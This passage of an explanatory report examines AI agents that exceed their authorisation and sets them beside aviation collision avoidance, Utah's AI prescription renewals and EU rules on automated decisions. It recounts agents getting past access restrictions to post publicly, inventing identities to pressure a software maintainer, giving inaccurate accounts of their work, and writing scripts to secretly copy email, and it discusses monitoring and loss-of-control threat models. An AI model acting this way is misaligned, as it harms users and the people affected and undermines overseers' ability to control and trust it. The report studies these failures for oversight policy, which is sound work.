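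Across 24 combinations of model, settings and supporting software, the share of tasks completed did not correlate with the rate of overstepping. Telling the models to reason for longer made almost no difference to that rate overall. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so much of the overstepping would continue even with security against outside attackers.

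Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of attempts, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. This difference may overstate how much asking would help in practice, because the user in these tests was another AI model instructed to refuse any unauthorised action an agent proposed. Claude Code's users, by contrast, approve nearly every permission prompt.

Explicitly stating the limits of a task can make an agent much less likely to exceed them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that contained rubbish alongside the only copy of some important passwords. Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what the user had agreed to, but it overstepped in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed only that statement. Users rarely write such statements, so a test that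 includes them may make an agent look safer than it is in ordinary work.

Qu and colleagues also found that the software around a model mattered more than the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask whether to continue, had rates of 0.2–4.5%, while three more permissive products had rates of 5.4–27.7%. However, Zhang and colleagues found only small differences between three software frameworks, including OpenHands. Its advantage may depend on the task or on how researchers set it up.

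*SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorised extra actions in 19.51% of coding tasks generated to bring them out. Zhang and colleagues' figure is very close, but both teams chose situations likely to produce such actions, so the match doesn't suggest a general rate of one in five.

### Cases disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions required a pull request on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour getting past restrictions on outside access, a stage at which earlier models had stopped.

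OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries cited the post. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing.

In a second case, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem through steps that could each look acceptable alone. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a term for this kind of overstepping, in which permitted steps lead to a forbidden one without any outside attack. It defines an agent's boundary by the data, tools, task scope and duration the user has allowed. An approver who sees only one command at a time has little chance to notice such a sequence.

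OpenAI paused use of the model and trained it to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can end the session if needed. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of safeguards in the following weeks. This supports the view that people can notice and correct such behaviour, at least when few people use a system and others are watching it.

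A week later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a more serious case in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that seven models attempted across 122 total runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

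The set-up was unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. But agents also exceeded the limits in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation. AISI hasn't established how far the agents distinguished real people from characters in a test.

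Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 exceeded the limits in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. These percentages don't reliably predict how each model would behave elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

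On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In tests, it sometimes carried on without asking for permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, which also weaken any review after the work is finished.

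Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early. Jain said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within limits. In a simpler case, a hospital would want a stock assistant to try another approved supplier when the usual one runs out, but not to open an account with an unapproved one.

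GPT-6 Astra, the released predecessor, had shown a similar problem in AISI's simulated tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds. A written limit therefore doesn't always work as well as it did for Claude Code in Qu and colleagues' tests. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently if it detected that the setting was a simulation.

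Anthropic reported on 9 October that one of its agents had submitted a federal form after being told not to (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. After its context (the text a model can draw on while it works) was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't certain, that training meant to help models resist malicious instructions caused this behaviour.

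### When people could have noticed

The table compares the main cases, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a cybersecurity evaluation, and a training run on 20 September in which an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. The causes it lists are inferences from the published accounts.

| Case | Limit exceeded | Chance to see it beforehand | Time until discovery | Likely cause |
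|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing access | Resources | The classifier checked the request | Blocked before it took effect | Goal and permissions |
| Failed upload | Domain | The classifier checked the upload | Blocked before it took effect | Goal, after an obstacle |
| Yue's inbox | Execution | None reported | While the agent was deleting | Permissions and a lost instruction |
| Public GitHub post | Domain | About an hour of attempts | Not reported | Goal and conflicting instructions |
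| AISI's exercise | Domain and side effects | No live monitoring of the exercise | Up to three days | Goal, permissions and test set-up |
| Hugging Face | Domain and side effects | None reported | About eight days from the start | Goal and test set-up |
| 20 September training run | Domain | None reported | 15 minutes | Permissions; goal unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Review and execution | Tests before release | Before release | Probably training for persistence |
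| Email scripts | Domain and side effects | The scripts existed but never ran | Not reported | Possibly safety training |

Approving a plan at the start would probably not have prevented most of these actions. Claude had no reason to propose a public site until the internal upload failed, and a plan for AISI's exercise need not have mentioned any real software project. To prevent them, the approver would have had to see each new step as it arose, or technical restrictions would have had to block it.

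Noticing a problem and stopping it can also take very different amounts of time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm 15 minutes into the September incident, but OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later. AISI took up to three days to notice its problem but contained it within an hour of noticing.

The goals in these cases were mostly narrow, such as solving one puzzle or posting one result, but nobody had limited the means the agents used to reach them. To find out whether changing the goal, the permissions or the instructions would help most, researchers would have to vary each one separately, as Qu and colleagues did with the statement of scope.

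### Why incidents give no rate

We can't tell from these cases how often agents exceed their tasks, because nobody has counted the tasks in which they could have done so. We can't tell from test results either, because we don't know what share of ordinary tasks contain a temptation like those in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. If 2% of an agent's tasks contained one, and it overstepped in 19.2% of those, it would overstep in about one task in 260. If 20% contained one, it would overstep in about one in 26.

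Public reports also leave out cases that people missed or kept private. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their 44 cases came from public English-language sources and may reflect which failures people report. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tens of thousands of possible breaches by their agents to investigate. Some may be harmless or duplicates, but if even a small fraction are genuine, the published cases are a tiny share of the total.

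The reports that do appear are often late and incomplete. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 public incidents compiled by Manifold Security, an AI security company. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the reports fully explained the root cause. Without that explanation, an outsider can't tell whether an agent misread its goal, had too many permissions or was in a badly designed test.

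A company could estimate how often its own agents overstep by comparing each action in a random sample of ordinary sessions, including those that raised no alarm, with what the user had asked for. If reviewers examined 3,000 sessions and found no overstepping, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000 sessions, provided they would have caught every case. The result would apply only to the agent's current model, permissions and kinds of work, so the company would have to repeat the review whenever one of these changed.

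## Aviation and medicine, where advice has been turned into action

Most of the agents in these incidents crossed a limit before anyone had decided whether to allow it. In aviation and medicine, regulators have sometimes openly decided to let a machine carry out actions it had previously only recommended. Two examples are an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a trial of AI prescription renewals in Utah. We can't use these cases to estimate how often such changes go unnoticed, because someone documented the steps in both.

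### A manoeuvre that lasts seconds

TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. It estimates the time until closest approach by dividing the distance to another aircraft by the closing speed. If that time gets too short, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. At cruising altitude it can do so about 35 seconds before closest approach, when two airliners meeting head-on at a combined 900 knots are still about 16 km apart. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

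At first, pilots always flew the manoeuvre themselves, and the rules were unclear about what to do if TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for them to climb and for the cargo crew to descend. One of the Russian crew pointed out the contradiction, but they followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators later found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

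In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the encounter is over. Pilots still flew the manoeuvre, but the rule took most of the decision away from them. This would barely change the system's rating on the Sheridan-Verplank scale, because the machine still only suggested an action and a person still carried it out.

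Pilots didn't always comply. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), by Kuchar and Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, discusses radar records from the Boston area in which only a small minority of pilots responded as quickly and firmly as the designers had assumed. Most of the others moved the right way, but late or too gently, and some went the opposite way, perhaps because they could see the other aircraft and trusted their own judgement.

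In 2009, European regulators certified an Airbus function that lets the A380's autopilot fly the TCAS manoeuvre. The pilots watch and can disconnect it at any time. If they are already flying by hand, the display guides them through the manoeuvre instead.

The machine now carries out the plan instead of the pilot, but the plan is as narrow as before. TCAS can issue commands only for a change in vertical speed to keep the aircraft apart, and its task ends when the conflict does. It can't reroute the flight or obtain more authority for the next encounter. It can cause side effects, such as a new conflict with a third aircraft, but engineers know what kinds to expect and can simulate them. This is the second route described for the storeroom, in which a system acts on its own within a narrow plan.

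### When software counts as advice

In American medicine, the law itself has to say when software is only advising. Congress excluded some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. (The FDA is the agency that regulates drugs and medical devices.) To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, it must also meet three further conditions:

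- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
- It is meant to let her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The last condition concerns what the software is designed for, not how doctors use it. A program can pass because a doctor could examine its reasons, even if she approves every recommendation in two seconds, so the test does little to detect approval given without review.

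In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on how to apply the test. The agency said it would generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate", if the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency did not define that phrase. The change makes it easier for software to go from offering several options to suggesting one, the step from level 3 to level 4 on the Sheridan-Verplank scale. Someone still has to judge that only one option is appropriate, and if the developer does, it makes much of the medical decision before the doctor sees anything.

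The FDA also now treats urgency as a reason to doubt that a professional can independently review a recommendation, though Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the agency's overall approach to urgent decisions hasn't changed and that it still hasn't said which decisions count as urgent. If the test applied to aircraft, a decision prompted by TCAS would clearly be urgent, since a pilot has no time to study the geometry of an encounter.

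Even a published change can be hard to notice. The FDA's commissioner presented the new guidance as promoting AI innovation, but Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the document never specifically mentions AI. The agency also issued it without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

The exemption in the guidance on decision support covers only software for health professionals. It does not cover systems that deal directly with patients, and Utah began testing such a system the same month.

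### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company testing an AI product. The state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

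A patient proves her identity and photographs her old prescription label or pill bottle. The system checks a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 permitted drugs, for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression.

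The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches a pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the system has acted |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

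News reports gave a different threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gave a similar account. The contract has no per-category threshold. Its list has at least nine drug categories, so the reported threshold would require at least 2,250 reviews before the system could act alone in all of them.

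The difference matters most for the riskier drugs. The blood-clot prevention category has four drugs, including apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. If patients were spread evenly across the list, about five of the first 250 would take a drug in that category. Even across the whole list, finding no dangerous errors in 250 cases would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one in 80.

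The contract specifies what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but not the results required to pass. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the system must demonstrate consistent safety before each step. Outsiders therefore know how many patients the first phase covers but not how good the results have to be.

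Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, the system recommended about 720 renewals, and physicians accepted 655 and wanted more information about 65. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases and usually agreed with the system's recommendation, leaving about 22 renewals that neither physician found appropriate on the information the system had gathered. The system passed the other 280 requests to physicians, who considered it too cautious in about 87 of them.

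These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Only disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it, because nobody rechecked the cases where the first physician agreed with the system. Automation bias could have led some physicians to agree wrongly, as it did in the experiments with clinicians. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another, and that an independent evaluation has begun.

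The usual renewal process is also a modest standard to meet. Doctronic points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. A system that asks every patient about side effects could be more careful than the practice it replaces, even if it is less careful than a doctor who examines the patient.

Utah has written down how the system's advice will become action, but the pilot has moved more slowly than its design allowed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. In October, physicians still had to approve every renewal the system recommended, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

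### Who could see the change in Utah

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason to continue the first phase, but the board was concerned that the system would later act without such a review.

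The contract also protects clinicians who are named as the prescriber for the system's decisions. State regulators agreed not to discipline a provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. A pharmacist or patient who saw only the name might assume a person had made the decision. To prevent this, the contract requires Doctronic to tell patients they are dealing with AI and to mark AI-generated renewals for pharmacists.

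The system could also be given more freedom to act without entering a new phase. After physicians judged some of its referrals too cautious, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the earlier results would then describe a more cautious system than the one in use. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns of this kind of "scope creep" in a commentary cited in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. She argues that once customers have accepted an AI tool, its supplier may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received.

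The state receives monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot in response to such problems. The contract lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list.

Utah has meanwhile given other systems a wider domain. In October, the company Nolla Health began using AI to write first prescriptions for acne, from a list of eight creams and other skin treatments. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. This time the company met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Two other pilots, for refills and pelvic floor therapy, need written approval before they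 reduce human oversight.

Each pilot program is narrow, and each expansion required a new agreement that outsiders could read. But the state has asked the licensing board to help assess about 40 more proposals. If many succeed, AI could take over a large part of routine care. Each agreement might be easy to judge on its own, but somebody would also need to assess their combined effect.

### What general-purpose agents lack

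A general-purpose agent such as Claude Code or OpenClaw has few of the features that made these changes visible.

| Feature | TCAS | Utah renewals | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | One climb or descent | Renewing a listed drug at the same dose | Whatever the user asks |
| Named authority | Aviation regulators | Two state offices | Usually the user, employer or supplier |
| Published threshold | Set warning times and certification standards | Patient numbers, but no pass mark | No common threshold for acting alone |
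| Failure data | Accident investigations, flight recordings and radar | Monthly company reports, with an outside evaluation begun | Partial company records and incident reports |

The fixed task makes the others easier to provide. Regulators can define failure for a climb or a renewal, count the failures, and set a threshold. An agent that both edits code and negotiates with vendors has no single failure rate that would justify letting it do both alone. The company that supplies the agent can also change a default for many users at once, as Anthropic did with auto mode, without asking an outside authority for approval.

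Agents also often lack a rule for conflicting instructions. The OpenAI model that published its results on GitHub had conflicting instructions about where to post them, much as the Russian crew did over Überlingen. A developer can rank the sources of instructions in advance, but the ranking must cover many more situations than a choice between a controller and TCAS.

Aviation also had more time and better evidence than most companies that deploy agents, yet it clarified its rule only after 71 people had died. A near-collision over Japan in January 2001 had already involved conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS. The record of failures was useful because investigators published what went wrong and an authority could change the rule for every airline.

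A hospital could still use Utah's method for parts of a general agent's work. It might check the stock assistant's first 250 glove orders before they go out and the next 1,000 afterwards, then sample 10% of later orders. It would have to set a pass mark first, restrict the assistant's login to those orders, and restart the checks if the assistant's supplier changed the model. The method would work less well for a standing goal of preventing shortages, because a single decision might be a three-year supply contract, and the hospital can't wait for 250 of those to learn whether the assistant makes them well.

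## Rules that distinguish advice from decision

Utah could write the limits for its prescription system into a contract, but a general law has to cover systems its drafters have never seen. It has to separate advice from decisions even though a person may follow such a system's advice almost every time.

To compare the rules, suppose the hospital buys a second AI system, which ranks applicants for nursing jobs. About 200 people apply for each vacancy. A manager may interview anyone she likes, but for 49 of the last 50 vacancies she has invited exactly the system's top ten.

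### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The word "solely" seems to let organisations easily avoid this rule by having a person sign off each result.

The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

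Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scores were automatic. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, it was less clear that a score counts as a decision. The Court held that it can, relying on the German court's finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. If a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, producing the score is itself the automated decision.

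The Court rejected a narrower reading, under which the score only prepares for the bank's decision, because it would leave people like OQ without an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one because it wouldn't have made the decision, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. The GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The person can then demand human intervention and contest the result. Outside these exceptions, automated decisions are prohibited even if nobody complains.

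The hospital's 49 vacancies out of 50 come close to "almost all cases". But the Court was concerned with a gap between two organisations, and that concern is weaker if the hospital runs the ranking system itself, because it can then explain both the ranking and the choice. The dispute would probably depend on whether the manager has a real part in the decision. Under guidelines that European data protection regulators revised in 2018, a token gesture is not enough, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

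An organisation might try to avoid the rule by occasionally departing from the ranking. If the manager invited nine of the top ten and one other person each time, she would overrule the system for every vacancy, but 189 of the 190 people outside the top ten would still be rejected. The Court's reasoning handles this better than an approval rate would, because it is based on how a low score affects the person who gets it. However, the judgment sets no percentage, and a regulator would need the hospital's records of rankings and invitations to calculate one.

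The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the wording moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the EU's member states seem to have dropped the change from an early draft. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, so the existing article still applies.

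### The EU AI Act

The AI Act starts from what a system is for. It places its main duties on *high-risk* systems, which include those for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm and doesn't materially influence decisions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard sets out four kinds of task that can qualify. The examples here follow the Act's own recitals:

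- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a document
- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a task that prepares for an assessment, such as translating the documents.

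The applicant ranking wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because the manager chooses from the order it produces. The Act also treats a system for a listed use as high-risk whenever it profiles people, which includes predicting their performance at work, so the ranking would be high-risk even if she overruled it half the time. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends much more on what she does with the ranking.

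In May 2026, the European Commission explained how it interprets these categories in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to Cuatrecasas, another law firm, a system that is part of a larger one, including an agentic one, doesn't qualify for the exemptions under the draft if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A supplier therefore couldn't avoid the duties by splitting the ranking into one program that extracts qualifications, another that compares them and a third that sorts the names.

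In the draft, the European Commission (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The system's design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much, especially if it gives recommendations. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

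Awareness is a weak remedy, though. Faulty advice misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial despite their training in evaluating AI output. A supplier could add a warning and an override button, and a hospital could hold a training day, without anyone learning whether managers notice bad rankings. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. An inspector could plant flawed rankings among real ones and count how many the managers catch.

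Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have each verified it separately. As long as neither sees the other's answer first, this should discourage them from relying on each other the way the two approvers in the Aghion-Tirole model do.

None of these high-risk duties applies to the hospital yet. Changes to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

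The stock assistant is unlikely to fall under either set of rules, even at stage 6, when it negotiates contracts with its own budget. Article 22 doesn't protect its suppliers because they are companies, and buying gloves isn't a listed use. Both sets of rules focus on harm to an identifiable person, so a system can act with a lot of freedom without being covered by either.

### What makes an AI company reassess a model

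The safety policies of AI companies, and newer laws on the most advanced models, mainly address catastrophic risks. They usually require tests when a new model might have passed a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives examples. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. One of Google DeepMind's was evidence that a model had substantially accelerated AI progress.

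Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that includes better training methods), or after six months' worth of further training and other improvements. These thresholds alone would not catch a change in permissions, because a company could give a model a new login or spending limit without making it more capable.

Other provisions cover some of what the thresholds miss. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to new models for release and to significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as major new features, that make its earlier assessment no longer applicable. It also covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what AI can do. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around regular Risk Reports, which can take account of changes between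 releases.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both companies have signed, goes further. Under the code, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, a company must update its report on a model if a change seriously undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. The code's examples of such changes include giving the model more tools and changing how other systems use it. The code also lists the level of human oversight among the sources of risk that companies should consider.

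California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and normally to send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months. They must also report certain incidents, including loss of control that causes death or injury. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

The frontier rules address tools and internal use, but they cover defaults and users' permissions less well. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it changed the way many people supervised the agent. That could arguably require an update under the EU code, but the company first judges whether such a change matters enough. If 10,000 users each write a rule that lets the agent run any Python script, the company hasn't changed anything, and no provision clearly requires a reassessment.

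### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that agents carry an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that states the highest of the paper's five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate. Developers would prepare an *autonomy case*, an argument with evidence that the agent never exceeds that level. An outside body would test the agent privately before issuing the certificate. That body could be a government agency such as AISI, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. Other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

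A certificate would apply only to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. If a developer gave the agent a tool for changing a database, the certificate would need renewal, even if the model stayed the same. The hospital's stock assistant would likewise need its certificate renewed when it gets its login to the ordering system. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates.

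The outside body would test how much involvement the agent needs from its user, so the result would depend on how the test user behaves. An agent might stop for every approval in the test and then work for someone who approves everything. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent such rubber-stamping and how to detect an agent that exploits an inattentive user to gain more autonomy. Renewal could also become a formality, because a popular agent may have thousands of users who each connect different tools, and no outside body could test every combination.

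### Separating capability from permission

ExxonMobil employees have described a system for use inside one company. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, give each AI system two ratings. One runs from C1 to C5 and describes what the system can do. The other describes what the company allows it to do:

- **A1:** It performs a single task when a person calls on it.
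- **A2:** It gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- **A3:** It acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, can be reversed or come with other protection against harm.
- **A4:** It pursues a goal within limits that people set beforehand, without approval for each step.
- **A5:** It makes and carries out decisions under a general policy.

The capability rating sets the highest level that reviewers can permit. Reviewers then use the company's risk questionnaire to choose a level, and if the risk is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the system.

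Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil allows less autonomy than they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work towards a goal on its own, but the company keeps it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It stays at A2, partly because an engineer can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

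This addresses the weakness of capability thresholds, since a change from advice to action requires a new decision even when the model is the same. ExxonMobil could also reverse that decision if conditions changed. But the company rates its own systems and decides how much risk is acceptable, so a manager who wants a system to act alone may be able to get the answers she needs. Zheng and colleagues don't compare accidents or errors with and without the scheme, and leave its evaluation to future work.

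Level A2 also relies heavily on the person who receives the advice. Zheng and colleagues expect a human reviewer to be able to catch a flawed recommendation, yet they note that nobody can check this system's outputs against independent facts. With about 80 reports per working day, the engineers may depend on the system to identify the important ones, though their company would still record the arrangement as advice.

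### The Loss of Control Playbook

Stix and colleagues recommend regulating an AI system's surroundings because researchers don't agree on which capabilities lead to loss of control, or at what level. They distinguish three things:

- The *deployment context* combines the place and the use. Software that transcribes old military documents is less risky than software that helps choose targets, although both work for the military.
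- *Affordances* are the opportunities that the surroundings give a system to affect the world, such as access to a social media site.
- *Permissions* determine which of those opportunities it may use. It might be able to read the site but lack permission to post.

For each affordance, reviewers should ask whether the task requires it, list every action it makes possible, and consider whether a future system could persuade people to grant more. They should give the system only the permissions the task needs, and repeat the review at set intervals and whenever the risks change. Stix and colleagues would treat critical infrastructure, military work and AI research as especially high-stakes, and would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

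An IT department could measure much of this by listing logins and what each one allows. But the playbook doesn't say who should check the department's work, and "the minimum the task needs" is a firm limit only after somebody has limited the task. For this week's glove orders, the stock assistant needs one supplier's order form and a fixed sum. If its task is to prevent all shortages, a manager could honestly say it needs a larger budget, every supplier's account and the power to sign contracts.

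Stix and colleagues doubt that these limits will last. They expect economic and strategic benefits to lead people to grant wider permissions until society reaches a *state of vulnerability*, in which a system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control if it malfunctions. They think a serious malfunction would then be very likely at some point, even if researchers had worked out how to give AI the right goals.

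The long-term chance of a disaster depends on how the yearly risk changes. A constant 1% risk each year adds up to about a 63% chance over a century, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds about 2%. The argument from accumulating risk is a good reason to keep reducing the risk, but it doesn't show that a disaster is close to inevitable.

The playbook also leaves out much of what happens when people gradually stop making decisions. Its recommendations concern events that do great damage, and it excludes human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature. It would not cover a society in which every system behaved well but people had given up all important decisions.

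### The applicant ranking under each rule

The rules give different answers for the same ranking and the same manager.

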